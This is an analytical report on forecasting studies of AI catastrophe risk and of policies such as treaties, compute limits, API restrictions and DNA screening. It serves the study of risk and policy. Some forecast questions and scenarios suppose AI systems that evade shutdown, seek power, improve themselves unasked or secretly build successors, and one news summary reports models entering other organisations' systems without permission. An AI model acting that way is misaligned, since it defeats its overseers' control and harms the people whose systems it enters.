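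Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI treaty has a 50% chance of passing by 2030. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with the treaty and 20% without it, so her current forecast is 15%. The calculation is:

- If the treaty passes: 0.10 × log(0.10/0.15) + 0.90 × log(0.90/0.85) = 0.0047
- If it does not: 0.20 × log(0.20/0.15) + 0.80 × log(0.80/0.85) = 0.0039
- Value of information: 0.5 × 0.0047 + 0.5 × 0.0039 = 0.0043

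This number is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers compared each result with the largest possible value, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. For a forecast of 15%, that maximum is 0.15 × log(1/0.15) + 0.85 × log(1/0.85) = 0.184. The treaty question therefore has about 2.4% of the maximum value.

Few questions scored much higher than this. The concerned group's best question for 2030, about the alignment researchers, had a median score of 2.43% of the maximum, and the sceptics' best had 1.15%. Different questions mattered most to different people. Taking each person's own best question, the median was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

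A forecaster's present forecast has to equal the average of their possible future forecasts, so someone with a very low forecast can't expect to change it much. For example, a forecaster who now says 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of later saying 1% or higher.

### Forecasts with and without a policy

Five of the 37 questions in the adversarial collaboration were about regulation, treaties or a pause. The table compares them with three questions about what AI systems can do. The forecasts are medians, and the ranks use each group's median value of information.

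| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not | Rank of 37 (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.75% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 22nd / no value |
| US rule requiring tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | no value / no value |
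| Intergovernmental AI safety body that includes the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 22.2% | 0.10% / 0.12% | 20th / 5th |
| "Muehlhauser policies" | 65% / 15% | 20% / 22.9% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 9th / 19th |
| "AI regulation" | 36% / 50% | 18% / 27.8% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 16th / 6th |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% | 4th / 8th |
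| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% | 12th / 7th |
| AI-controlled robot assembles a complicated model car | 20% / 5% | 25% / 20% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11th / no value |

Both quoted labels come from the study. "Muehlhauser policies" apparently refers to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy.

The pause had the largest apparent effect. The concerned group's median risk was almost 13 percentage points lower with a pause than without one, a reduction of more than half. With AI regulation, it was almost ten points lower, or about a third. The difference was about five points for the safety body and about three for the Muehlhauser policies.

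For the sceptics, AI regulation lowered the risk by 0.04 percentage points, from 0.14% to 0.10%. That is less than a two-hundredth of the concerned group's reduction in percentage points, but as a fraction of the starting risk it is 29%, close to the concerned group's 35%. This is a small piece of evidence for Karger's suggestion that people who disagree about the size of the risk might still agree about policies. The similarity doesn't extend to the pause, which lowered the sceptics' figure by only a tenth. Each group had eleven people and the sceptics' answers were very close to zero, so any of these fractions could change if one or two people changed their answers.

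These gaps may not measure the policies' effects. Participants mostly gave their forecast for a world in which the event had happened, taking into account anything else they might infer about the world from it. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore decline to say whether participants thought a particular policy would help.

The testing rule has the most surprising result in the table. The concerned group thought the rule very likely and the sceptics thought it unlikely, but it made no difference to the median risk estimate in either group. The reason is unknown, because participants spent no more than ten minutes on this question and wrote few explanations. The question doesn't specify which systems need tests, how strict the tests must be, or whether a developer may release a system that fails, so a forecaster could reasonably expect little effect from a rule that might require almost nothing.

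Policy questions ranked about as high as ordinary questions about AI capabilities. For the concerned group, they ranked among questions about coding, robotics and mathematics. For the sceptics, the questions about the safety body and AI regulation ranked above most capability questions, although each had only 0.02% to 0.03% of the maximum value. Ranking by percentage of the maximum instead would have moved the safety body question from 20th to seventh for the concerned group.

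The capability question that stood out asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. If so, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%. This question also reduced expected disagreement the most. Even so, for a typical pair of opponents who were 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer would narrow the gap by only about one point on average, mostly because the concerned person would worry less if evaluators did not find these abilities.

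Finding out whether governments adopt the Muehlhauser policies would probably increase disagreement between the two groups. If governments adopted them, every concerned participant who answered would worry less, while the median sceptic's level of concern would not change. But the sceptics thought adoption unlikely, and if they are right, the concerned group will become more worried and the gap will grow.

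### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues looked for cruxes by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that would change this forecast a lot, usually one for each of three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. For each event, they estimated the risk if it happened. The researchers asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

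The resulting diagram is a conditional tree, in which each event splits into a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, and each path ends in a new forecast of extinction. In one tree, seven superforecasters started from an average extinction risk of 0.94%. One event was that experts would judge by 2030 that people could soon make an extinction-level pathogen cheaply. Another was that, by 2050, AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would respond ineffectively. The average forecast rose to 6.21% if both events happened and fell by about half if neither did.

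Staff turned the interview answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used the results to help choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each listed question, while eleven experts answered a few questions each. In this survey, the superforecasters' average estimate of AI risk was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. All eight superforecasters had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration.

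Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Several of the questions with full ratings involve government policy or company conduct, usually combined with something else. The table shows how much each event would multiply the average forecaster's risk estimate. The ranking covers 23 questions, including ten from the websites.

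| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: rank of 23 | Experts: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively (2050) | 6% | 23 | 1st | not asked |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power (2050) | 38% | 2.4 | 4th | 1.4 |
| Governments give AI a role in nuclear weapons control, or experts worry about it (2030) | 18% | 1.5 | 7th | not asked |
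| High AI spending, difficult alignment and little political attention to safety (2070) | 38% | 1.3 | 8th | 4.2 |
| AI arms race between states or companies (2030) | 39% | 1.0 | 14th | 1.1 |
| AI outscores graduate students in an expert-run exam (2040) | 53% | 1.0 | 16th | 1.4 |

The top question ranks first largely because of one person's strong opinion. It also combines a terrible accident with a failed response, so it can't show how much a good response would help. The question about political attention also combines two factors, because it assumes that alignment is difficult. Experts associated it with the largest increase in risk of any question they rated, but part of that increase must come from this assumption. Only five experts answered it.

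The only clear policy question asked whether the United States would limit computing power before 2050. For these superforecasters, it ranked 17th, with 0.13% of the maximum value, just below the question about whether AI could match graduate students on an exam, at 0.14%. The score doesn't show whether they thought a limit would raise or lower the risk. Any legal limit on the hardware available to a person or company would count, even one from a single town, and that would give a forecaster little reason to change a forecast of human extinction.

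The interviews produced more ideas about policy than this ranking suggests. One expert's warning sign was that the world had not responded to powerful AI with adequate regulation by 2040, but staff never finished writing the question. Another expert's was a lack of progress on AI discourse and regulation by 2030. The finished version of that question measured private investment and public opinion, but not regulation.

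Other questions were about an intergovernmental safety body or company practice, such as whether less than 5% of a leading lab's researchers worked on the most serious safety problems. None of them was in the 20-minute survey. The quick ratings that helped to exclude them were unreliable. For the 2030 questions, these ratings barely correlated with the same people's later, slower ratings. A question about revenue from AI scored zero with every superforecaster in the quick round but came third of 23 in the full ranking.

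Forecasters also found the task hard. Many at first gave probabilities that contradicted each other. For example, someone might put the risk of extinction at 1%, the chance of an event at 20%, and the risk of extinction after that event at 10%. But a 10% risk following an event with a 20% chance implies an overall risk of at least 2%. The survey software prompted people to correct such answers, but the corrected forecasts could still be poorly considered.

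### Why an effective policy can score low

Value of information depends on both how likely a policy is to pass and how much it would change the risk. The table uses the same risks as the treaty example, 10% with the treaty and 20% without it, and varies only the treaty's chance of passing.

| Chance the treaty passes | Current forecast of catastrophe | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|
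| 5% | 19.5% | 0.36% |
| 50% | 15% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 10.5% | 0.62% |

The treaty halves the risk in every row, but the question is worth almost seven times as much when the treaty has a 50% chance of passing as when it will almost certainly fail. The question is also worth little when the treaty will almost certainly pass, because the forecaster already expects it to. This is probably the main reason the six-month pause ranked only 22nd for the concerned group, who associated it with a much lower risk but gave it a 5% chance of happening.

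A low score helps someone decide which future events to watch, but it is much less useful to a government deciding whether to adopt a policy, because the government can itself change the chance that the policy passes. The government should ignore the ranking and look at the difference between the forecasts with and without the policy.

A question can also score low when a policy would reduce the risk but its passage would be a sign that the risk had grown. Suppose a law would lower the risk by five points, but legislators would pass it only after alarming developments in AI had raised the risk by five points. A forecaster who accounts for both effects would give the same risk whether or not the law passes, so the question would score zero.

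A low score also doesn't mean that forecasters oppose a policy. Many sceptics thought their own estimates of the danger were worryingly high. One of them wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity.

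## The 2023 Metaculus workshop on compute limits, API restrictions and export controls

In spring 2023, Metaculus held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways with the Future of Life Institute to forecast what would happen with and without particular policies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, had published an open letter weeks earlier asking AI developers to pause their most advanced work for six months. About 20 people took part, some of them Metaculus Pro Forecasters and the others specialists in AI or AI policy. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes the method and results.

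### From four stories to forecasting questions

The organisers began by writing four scenarios for the world in 2030. The scenarios differ in how suddenly AI improves, whether one developer or several lead the field, and whether companies and countries cooperate or compete.

In the story "The Pause Perdures", society has decided to keep AI at roughly the level of GPT-4 or GPT-5 and enforces the limit through laws and norms. In "Gatekeeper", an international non-profit controls the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement stops anyone from building a rival. In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems and people hand more and more decisions to them. By 2030 the human population is falling sharply, though few people know it. In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to build better AI in 2028, and humanity is extinct two years later.

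Experts then named developments that would make one story or another more likely. The organisers worked with them to rank these "indicators" and to find US government policies, or agreements between leading AI companies, that might affect the top twenty or so. They wrote forecasting questions about the results.

In a longer version of the pause story, a terrorist group uses a language model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in five countries. The United States responds by seeking a treaty against training runs above 10^28 operations. China joins to keep its access to advanced chips, and governments require chips that they can track and shut down remotely. The workshop produced a question resembling each step. Participants forecast whether an AI catastrophe would make US compute limits more likely, whether the United States and China would sign a treaty on training runs, and whether chips would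 have to carry software that tracks their use.

Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one Pro Forecaster answered the questions. For some questions, they estimated how likely a policy would be if an event such as an accident had or had not happened. For others, they estimated how a policy would change the chance of a later, more serious development.

Two of the four stories end in disaster by 2030, but they were not predictions. The median forecast was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. That is still high compared with the 2022 tournament, where the median superforecaster gave about the same probability for the whole period to 2100.

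### Agent programs that improve themselves

Shortly before the workshop, programmers released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two early "agent" programs. An agent program gives a language model a goal, then repeatedly asks it for the next step, carries that step out and reports the result back. It usually reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which the model's developer provides so that other software can use the model.

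Participants worried that such an agent might rewrite its own wrapper to work better, and that the improved agent might then do the same, without any change to the language model inside. They considered two policies that might prevent this. API restrictions would stop models from calling their own APIs in ways that could start this loop. Model export controls, despite their name, would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to publish a language model above a set level of power for others to download.

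The table gives the median forecasts for these policies and for compute limits, which cap the computing power a developer may use to train a model.

| Policy | Outcome | Without the policy | With the policy | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | Agents repeatedly improve their own wrappers | 90% | 67% | 23 points lower (26%) |
| API restrictions and model export controls | Agents repeatedly improve their own wrappers | 90% (one policy or neither) | 60% | 30 points lower (33%) |
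| Compute limits | More than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 | 51% | 68% | 17 points higher (33%) |

At first sight, API restrictions account for most of the reduction in self-improvement, and export controls add only seven points. The participants' other answers point the other way. They gave API restrictions a 7% chance of becoming policy by 2027, and both policies together a 5% chance. In about five of every seven cases with API restrictions, then, export controls would be in force too, and the 67% forecast mostly describes a world with both. If *x* is the chance of self-improvement with API restrictions alone, then:

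(5/7) × 60% + (2/7) × *x* = 67%

This gives an *x* of about 85%. On these figures, API restrictions alone would lower the chance of self-improvement by only about five points, and most of the reduction would depend on having export controls as well. There is a plausible reason for this. People who download a model can run it on their own computers, where no API provider can block its requests. (They could also download a model that someone had published outside the United States, which a US ban would not prevent.)

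However, the calculation treats several medians as one person's consistent forecasts, though different people may have answered each question. Aldred also gives no forecast for export controls alone. The workshop is therefore evidence that participants expected the two policies together to help, but it doesn't show how much each would contribute.

Even with the combined policies, participants thought self-improvement was more likely than not. They also thought the policies were so unlikely to be adopted that they barely affected the overall forecast. For example, participants put the chance of self-improvement at 67% with API restrictions and 90% without them. With a 7% chance of restrictions, the overall chance is 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90%, or 88.4%. A campaign that raised the chance of restrictions from 7% to 17% would lower this by 2.3 points.

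### Compute limits and the number of developers

Participants forecast the chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier of AI in 2030, with and without compute limits. Aldred gives the figures as "51% vs 68%" without labelling them, and the order of the two forecasts varies across his comparisons. The 68% must be the forecast with limits, because he writes that participants expected compute limits to increase the number of frontier developers slightly.

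The participants reasoned that the richest companies could no longer pull ahead by using more computing power, so more of their rivals would keep up. This could be bad for safety if more competitors meant a more intense race. The group that discussed the question agreed on this danger but thought that the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh it. The group therefore favoured the policy on balance, although someone who saw only the 17-point increase in an arguably harmful outcome could easily conclude that it opposed the policy.

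The even chance of more than ten developers in 2030 also fits poorly with another forecast. Participants expected about four developers, with an upper quartile of seven, to be at the forefront when someone built transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The two questions had different dates, and perhaps different definitions of the frontier, which may explain the mismatch. In the question about transformative AI, a developer counted if its training run used computing power within a factor of ten of the run that produced the breakthrough.

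### From self-improvement to catastrophe

An agent that rewrites its wrapper has not harmed anyone. It might become slightly better at booking flights and then stop improving, or it might be the start of something uncontrollable. To turn the workshop's result into a change in catastrophe risk, forecasters would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe if self-improvement happens (*a*) and if it does not (*b*). If API restrictions affected the risk only by making self-improvement less likely, they would reduce it by:

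(0.90 − 0.67) × (*a* − *b*)

The workshop produced neither *a* nor *b*, but its other forecasts limit how large the answer can be. Participants gave a 2% chance of a global catastrophe by 2030. Assuming the self-improvement forecasts cover the same period, the two unknowns have to satisfy:

0.884 × *a* + 0.116 × *b* = 2%

The largest possible value of *a* is about 2.3%, when *b* is zero. API restrictions would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by at most half a percentage point, or about a quarter of the risk without them. If *a* were 2.1% and *b* 1.2%, which would also fit, the reduction would be only 0.2 points. Both reductions are far smaller than the 23 points in the table. Participants thought that this kind of self-improvement was very likely and that a global catastrophe by 2030 was not, so they can't have expected self-improvement to lead quickly to catastrophe in most cases.

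This limit applies only if restrictions reduce risk solely through their effect on self-improving agents. Model export controls, for example, might also keep a powerful model away from terrorists, which would reduce the risk even if no agent ever improved itself. It would have been more useful to ask directly how likely a global catastrophe is by 2030 with the policy and without it. The forecasts are even less informative about compute limits, because a forecaster would need to weigh the danger of more competitors against the benefit of slower progress.

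### Five or six people to a question

On average, five or six people answered each question. Aldred warns that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience", meaning that further thought or evidence could easily change them.

The participants weren't a random sample, but even if they had been, a median of five answers would be weak evidence of wider opinion. Five people drawn at random from a large group of similar specialists would each have an even chance of being above the group's true median, so the chance that all five fall on the same side of it is 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 6%. A 95% confidence interval would therefore have to be wider than the range from the lowest answer to the highest. Aldred doesn't give these ranges, so readers can't tell whether the 67% came from people who nearly agreed or from people whose answers ran from, say, 20% to 95%.

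All the figures pool Pro Forecasters with experts. A team needed only one Pro Forecaster, so some medians may come from one Pro Forecaster and four or five experts, and the Pro Forecaster's answer would have little effect on them. The results therefore can't show whether the two groups disagreed about policies the way superforecasters and experts disagreed about risk in the 2022 tournament. There is also no comparison of forecasts before and after discussion.

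The two organisations that ran the workshop also chose which stories and policies to consider. One was publicly campaigning for a pause, and the two have close ties. Filan (2025) describes Anthony Aguirre as the man behind both. A group with different priorities might have asked about different policies, such as making developers legally liable for harm, but none of this is evidence that anyone influenced the forecasts.

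More workshops could have fixed some of these problems. Aldred announced a series of them, with the next due in June 2023, but there seem to be no published results from any, and they may never have taken place. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) covers its film about AI and nuclear weapons, its awards and its grants, but does not mention the first workshop or any later ones. Petrini and Erkers later wrote scenarios for a separate Foresight Institute project that is also called AI Pathways.

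### Would anyone adopt the policies?

Participants doubted that the US government would do anything before 2027 that noticeably reduced existential risk. The table compares their forecasts with events up to early December 2026.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, from 2023, but revoked in 2025 |
| US compute limits by 2025 | 10%, or 30% after a moderate AI catastrophe | No |
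| US compute limits by 2027 | 15% | No |
| API restrictions by 2027 | 7% | No |
| API restrictions and model export controls by 2027 | 5% | No |
| Joint commitment by three of the largest AI labs to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes, in 2024 |
| US president publicly opposes racing to build AI by 2025 | 8.5% | No |
| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes, in 2024 |
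| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in a 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
| Chips must carry usage-tracking software by 2028 | 7% | Not yet due |
| US–China treaty on transparency about training runs by 2030 | 16% | Not yet due |

In October 2023, five months after Aldred published the results, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to tell the federal government about training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The forecast therefore turned out wrong if the question only required a rule to take effect before 2026, but right if the rule still had to be in force at that date. One 15% event coming true doesn't show that the forecast was poor, since about one in seven should. But Biden needed no vote in Congress because he used powers he already had under a 1950 law, the Defense Production Act, and forecasters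 who were thinking mainly about how slowly Congress works could have missed this route.

Congress has been as slow as they expected. House members introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make developers report dangerous capabilities in their models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

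The draft SAFE AI Act is the bill closest to the workshop's ideas. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, which could include computing power. CAISI could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage, and less than a month of 2026 is left, so it can't bring in compute limits by 2027.

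The White House has again moved faster. Hashim and colleagues report that it has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Another new bill, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, which they say would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. It is a matter of judgement whether any of this reduces existential risk enough to count as "meaningful" under the workshop's definition, but a reader of the 2023 forecasts would probably have expected less government involvement by now.

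The 50% forecast about AI labs is harder to settle because the answer depends largely on what counts as a constraint. In May 2024, 16 technology companies announced voluntary safety commitments before a summit in Seoul, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). The signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This promise seems to meet the wording of the question, although the companies could choose thresholds too high to ever stop them.

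A newer agreement, a White House accord signed in September 2026, is a weaker candidate because a company could meet all four of its requirements while building more capable models as fast as it liked. The heads or senior executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the requirements: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members.

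The accord is also a rough test of an idea raised repeatedly in the workshop, that a "warning shot" might make governments much more likely to act. Participants thought compute limits by 2025 were three times as likely if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, because the catastrophe might make politicians consider measures they would otherwise reject. They gave such a catastrophe an 80% chance of happening by 2030. If limits do tend to follow disasters, they will coincide with high risk even when they reduce it.

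In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. Whether these incidents were a "moderate catastrophe" is debatable, because the workshop's definition depends on officials' public concern rather than the amount of damage.

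If the incidents count, the first response was much milder than a compute limit. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The stronger bills followed about two months later, which fits the participants' expectation that incidents would make policy more likely. But their forecast was about adopted limits, and Congress has not yet passed any of these bills.

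## The 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics and safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts of how likely people are to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, how much large language models (LLMs) might add to this risk, and how much of it two safeguards would remove. Tetlock and Karger are among the co-authors. The study covers only epidemics, but unlike the Metaculus participants, its forecasters estimated how policies would change the chance of a disaster.

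An epidemic that barely met this threshold would kill about one eight-thousandth as many people as a global catastrophe under the tournament's definition. Any human-caused epidemic that meets the threshold also counts, whether or not AI played a part. The study's forecasts therefore can't be read as probabilities of an AI catastrophe. They do come from superforecasters and experts and cover named policies, which are more specific than most in the adversarial collaboration.

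### Who answered

The researchers looked for experts among the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and staff of biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts who took part, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 only in biosecurity and 8 only in laboratory biology. More than three-quarters had a doctorate. The other 22 participants were superforecasters.

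These experts' knowledge of laboratories and biological weapons gave them no special ability to predict how fast AI would improve. Most expected one of the capabilities in the study to arrive after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had it by April 2025. This mistake matters less for the conditional forecasts, because the researchers told participants to assume that the capability had arrived.

The choice of experts may matter more for the forecasts about safeguards. Some people who attend biosecurity workshops or work at think tanks have probably argued for these same measures, perhaps with good reason, but a panel that includes a policy's supporters could overrate it. The superforecasters are a useful check because the researchers invited them for their results in geopolitical tournaments. They too expected the safeguards to cancel most of the risk that AI would add.

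### What the researchers asked

Participants first estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with no condition attached. They then considered thirteen scenarios about what LLMs could do. In one, an LLM had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Participants assumed an LLM had reached such a result in the first quarter of 2026 and forecast the 2028 risk again.

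This left about two years between the test result and the year being forecast. Someone could misuse the model in that time, but governments and companies could also respond. A participant who expected a strong response would give a lower forecast than one who expected none, even if they agreed about how dangerous the model was.

For the safeguards, the researchers described an ability in the real world instead of a test score. Participants assumed that AI had enabled a share of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The share was 10% in one version and 50% in the other. They then forecast the risk again with safeguards in place:

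- **AI safeguards.** Frontier models have to be proprietary, so that the public can't download their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Developers also protect them against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions.
- **DNA screening.** Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

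The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shortens the first of these to "LLM safeguards", which includes a rule against publishing the most capable models. That rule would be far more controversial than the filters that companies already add to their chatbots, and a reader could easily take the phrase to mean only those filters.

The assumption about non-experts is also a little hard to reconcile with safeguards. If AI has already enabled half of them to make the virus, a measure that stops AI from helping comes too late, and only the screening could still reduce the risk much. Most participants probably assumed instead that AI could help this many people if there were no safeguards. Someone who read the question literally would expect the AI safeguards to reduce the risk much less.

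### How much the safeguards changed the forecast

The table shows the experts' median forecasts for 2028. The last column gives the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years if the yearly risk stayed the same.

| Assumption | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
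| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The effect of the two safeguards together is:

- In percentage points: 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85
- As a share of the risk without them: 0.85 ÷ 1.25 = 68%
- As a share of the risk that AI had added: 0.85 ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) = 89%

The 89% figure is useful for judging whether safeguards could offset the risk that AI adds. A government comparing this policy with others should use the reduction of 0.85 percentage points, because it would care about preventing an epidemic whether or not AI helped cause it. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that reduction would prevent at least 850 deaths per year in expectation. The true number could be much higher, since an epidemic might kill millions. Even with both safeguards, the risk would be a third higher than the baseline.

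People tend to answer in round numbers, and small changes in their answers can shift the result. If the last median had been 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the safeguards would have removed 79% of the added risk instead of 89%. It is safer to say they would remove most of it than to quote the exact figure as if it were a measurement.

The baseline, like any unconditional forecast, also includes some chance that the condition will come true, which here means that AI will have given non-experts this ability by 2028. Suppose a participant whose forecasts match the medians puts that chance at 10%, and *r* is the risk if AI does not have the ability. Then:

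0.1 × 1.25% + 0.9 × *r* = 0.3%

This gives an *r* of about 0.19%. Measured from that value, AI adds 1.06 points instead of 0.95, and the safeguards remove 80% of the addition instead of 89%. The correction doesn't change the 68% figure, and it is probably smaller for most participants, who expected AI to take longer.

The experts forecast a higher risk if AI scores well on a virology test (1.5%) than if it actually enables half of non-experts to make a virus (1.25%). One would expect the opposite, because a model might pass a test without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. The difference may just be noise, or participants may have taken the test score as a sign that AI had become more capable in other ways, including ways that would help trained scientists. It would be a mistake to read much into differences this small between scenarios.

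### Agreement between the groups and disagreement within them

With both safeguards, the experts' forecast also returned nearly to the baseline in the version where AI had enabled 10% of non-experts. Superforecasters gave similar forecasts to the experts across the capability scenarios, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

This agreement is surprising because, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament generally gave lower biological risks than the specialists did. The size of the event may explain the agreement. Natural epidemics have killed more than 100,000 people many times, so both groups had something familiar to start from. The two studies also recruited their experts differently. The nearer date can't explain the agreement, because in the tournament the two groups' forecasts of extinction from AI differed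 by the largest factor for the nearest date.

However, the groups are too small to rule out moderate differences. The researchers put 95% confidence intervals around the experts' medians. When 46 answers are ranked by size, a standard interval of this kind runs from about the 16th answer to the 31st. With 22 answers, it runs from about the 6th to the 17th, which is more than half of the group.

Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 superforecasters and experts nearly the same baseline question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. The assumption about influenza virus changed the experts' median in the 2025 study by a factor of about four, so forecasts may depend more on who is asked than on the scenario.

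### Laws on paper and laws in force

Forecasters answered the safeguard questions on the assumption that major economies had already passed screening laws and developers had already protected their models. In practice, most of the difficulty is in getting those measures in place. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues that screening should be compulsory and consistent across countries, and that the world is not on track to achieve this before high-risk models are widely available. Presidents Biden and Trump both issued executive orders that made federal funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. This condition does not apply to buyers without federal funding.

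In June 2026, life scientists, AI developers and others were still asking US legislators for a law requiring screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). They wanted it to cover equipment for making synthetic DNA as well as orders, which goes further than the condition in the study. Christine Wormuth, who heads the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, has also signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, which she described as a practical way to reduce the risk while AI tools advance faster than safeguards.

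It isn't clear how much evasion the experts allowed for in their 0.4% forecast. Some may have assumed that a few companies would break the law, and others that all would comply. If real laws achieved only half of the reduction, the risk would be about 0.83%, nearly three times the baseline.

Partial coverage could deliver less than a proportional share of the benefit. If nine out of ten companies screened their orders, a determined buyer would look for the tenth. A rule requiring models to stay closed could also lose effectiveness if a developer in a country without the rule published an equally capable model.

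### Back to normal by habit

The forecast with both safeguards is suspiciously close to the first number that participants gave. Someone who wrote down 0.3%, then raised it to 1.25% because of AI, could easily answer "a bit more than 0.3%" when the researchers added two sensible safeguards, without thinking about how many attacks the safeguards would stop. The result would then show that participants expect the safeguards to reduce the risk, but not by how much.

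There is some reason to take this worry seriously. Screening would hinder anyone who tried to order dangerous DNA, including people who needed no help from AI. If it works well, it should also lower the ordinary risk, so the forecast with both safeguards could have fallen below the baseline. Instead, the median stayed just above it.

But this could also be a considered judgement. Much of the baseline risk may come from causes that these safeguards hardly affect, such as a government weapons programme or an accident at a legitimate laboratory. The later survey by Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused, and participants in the 2025 study may have done the same. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI may lead to more accidents by increasing the amount of advanced biological work and the number of people who attempt it. Jailbreak protections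 and customer checks are meant to stop people who intend harm, so they would do less to prevent accidents at a well-meaning but careless laboratory.

In the version with 10% of non-experts, the forecast with safeguards was also close to the baseline. Habit would produce that result, but so would a sincere belief that the safeguards cancel most of the risk AI adds. A future study could tell the two apart by giving the safeguard scenario to people who had not first given a baseline. It could also ask how much screening would reduce the risk if AI gave attackers no help. A participant who answered "by half" could then hardly claim that screening would only restore the baseline once AI was involved.

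### Several policies in one forecast

The 0.4% forecast applies if closed models, jailbreak protections and compulsory screening are all in place. A government is unlikely to get all three. Screening has drawn support from both parties in the United States, according to Transformer. Closed models would mean stopping companies from publishing their most capable work. Screening alone is more likely, so its separate effect matters more to a legislator than the combined effect.

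The experts thought that both the AI safeguards and the screening could lower the risk, but the combined figure is consistent with very different contributions from each. If each prevented 43% of the epidemics that would otherwise happen, the first would lower the risk from 1.25% to about 0.71%, and the second would lower it further to about 0.4%. The total would be the same if screening prevented 60% and the AI safeguards 20%. In the second case, a country that passed only the screening law would get most of the benefit, while one that only regulated AI would get little.

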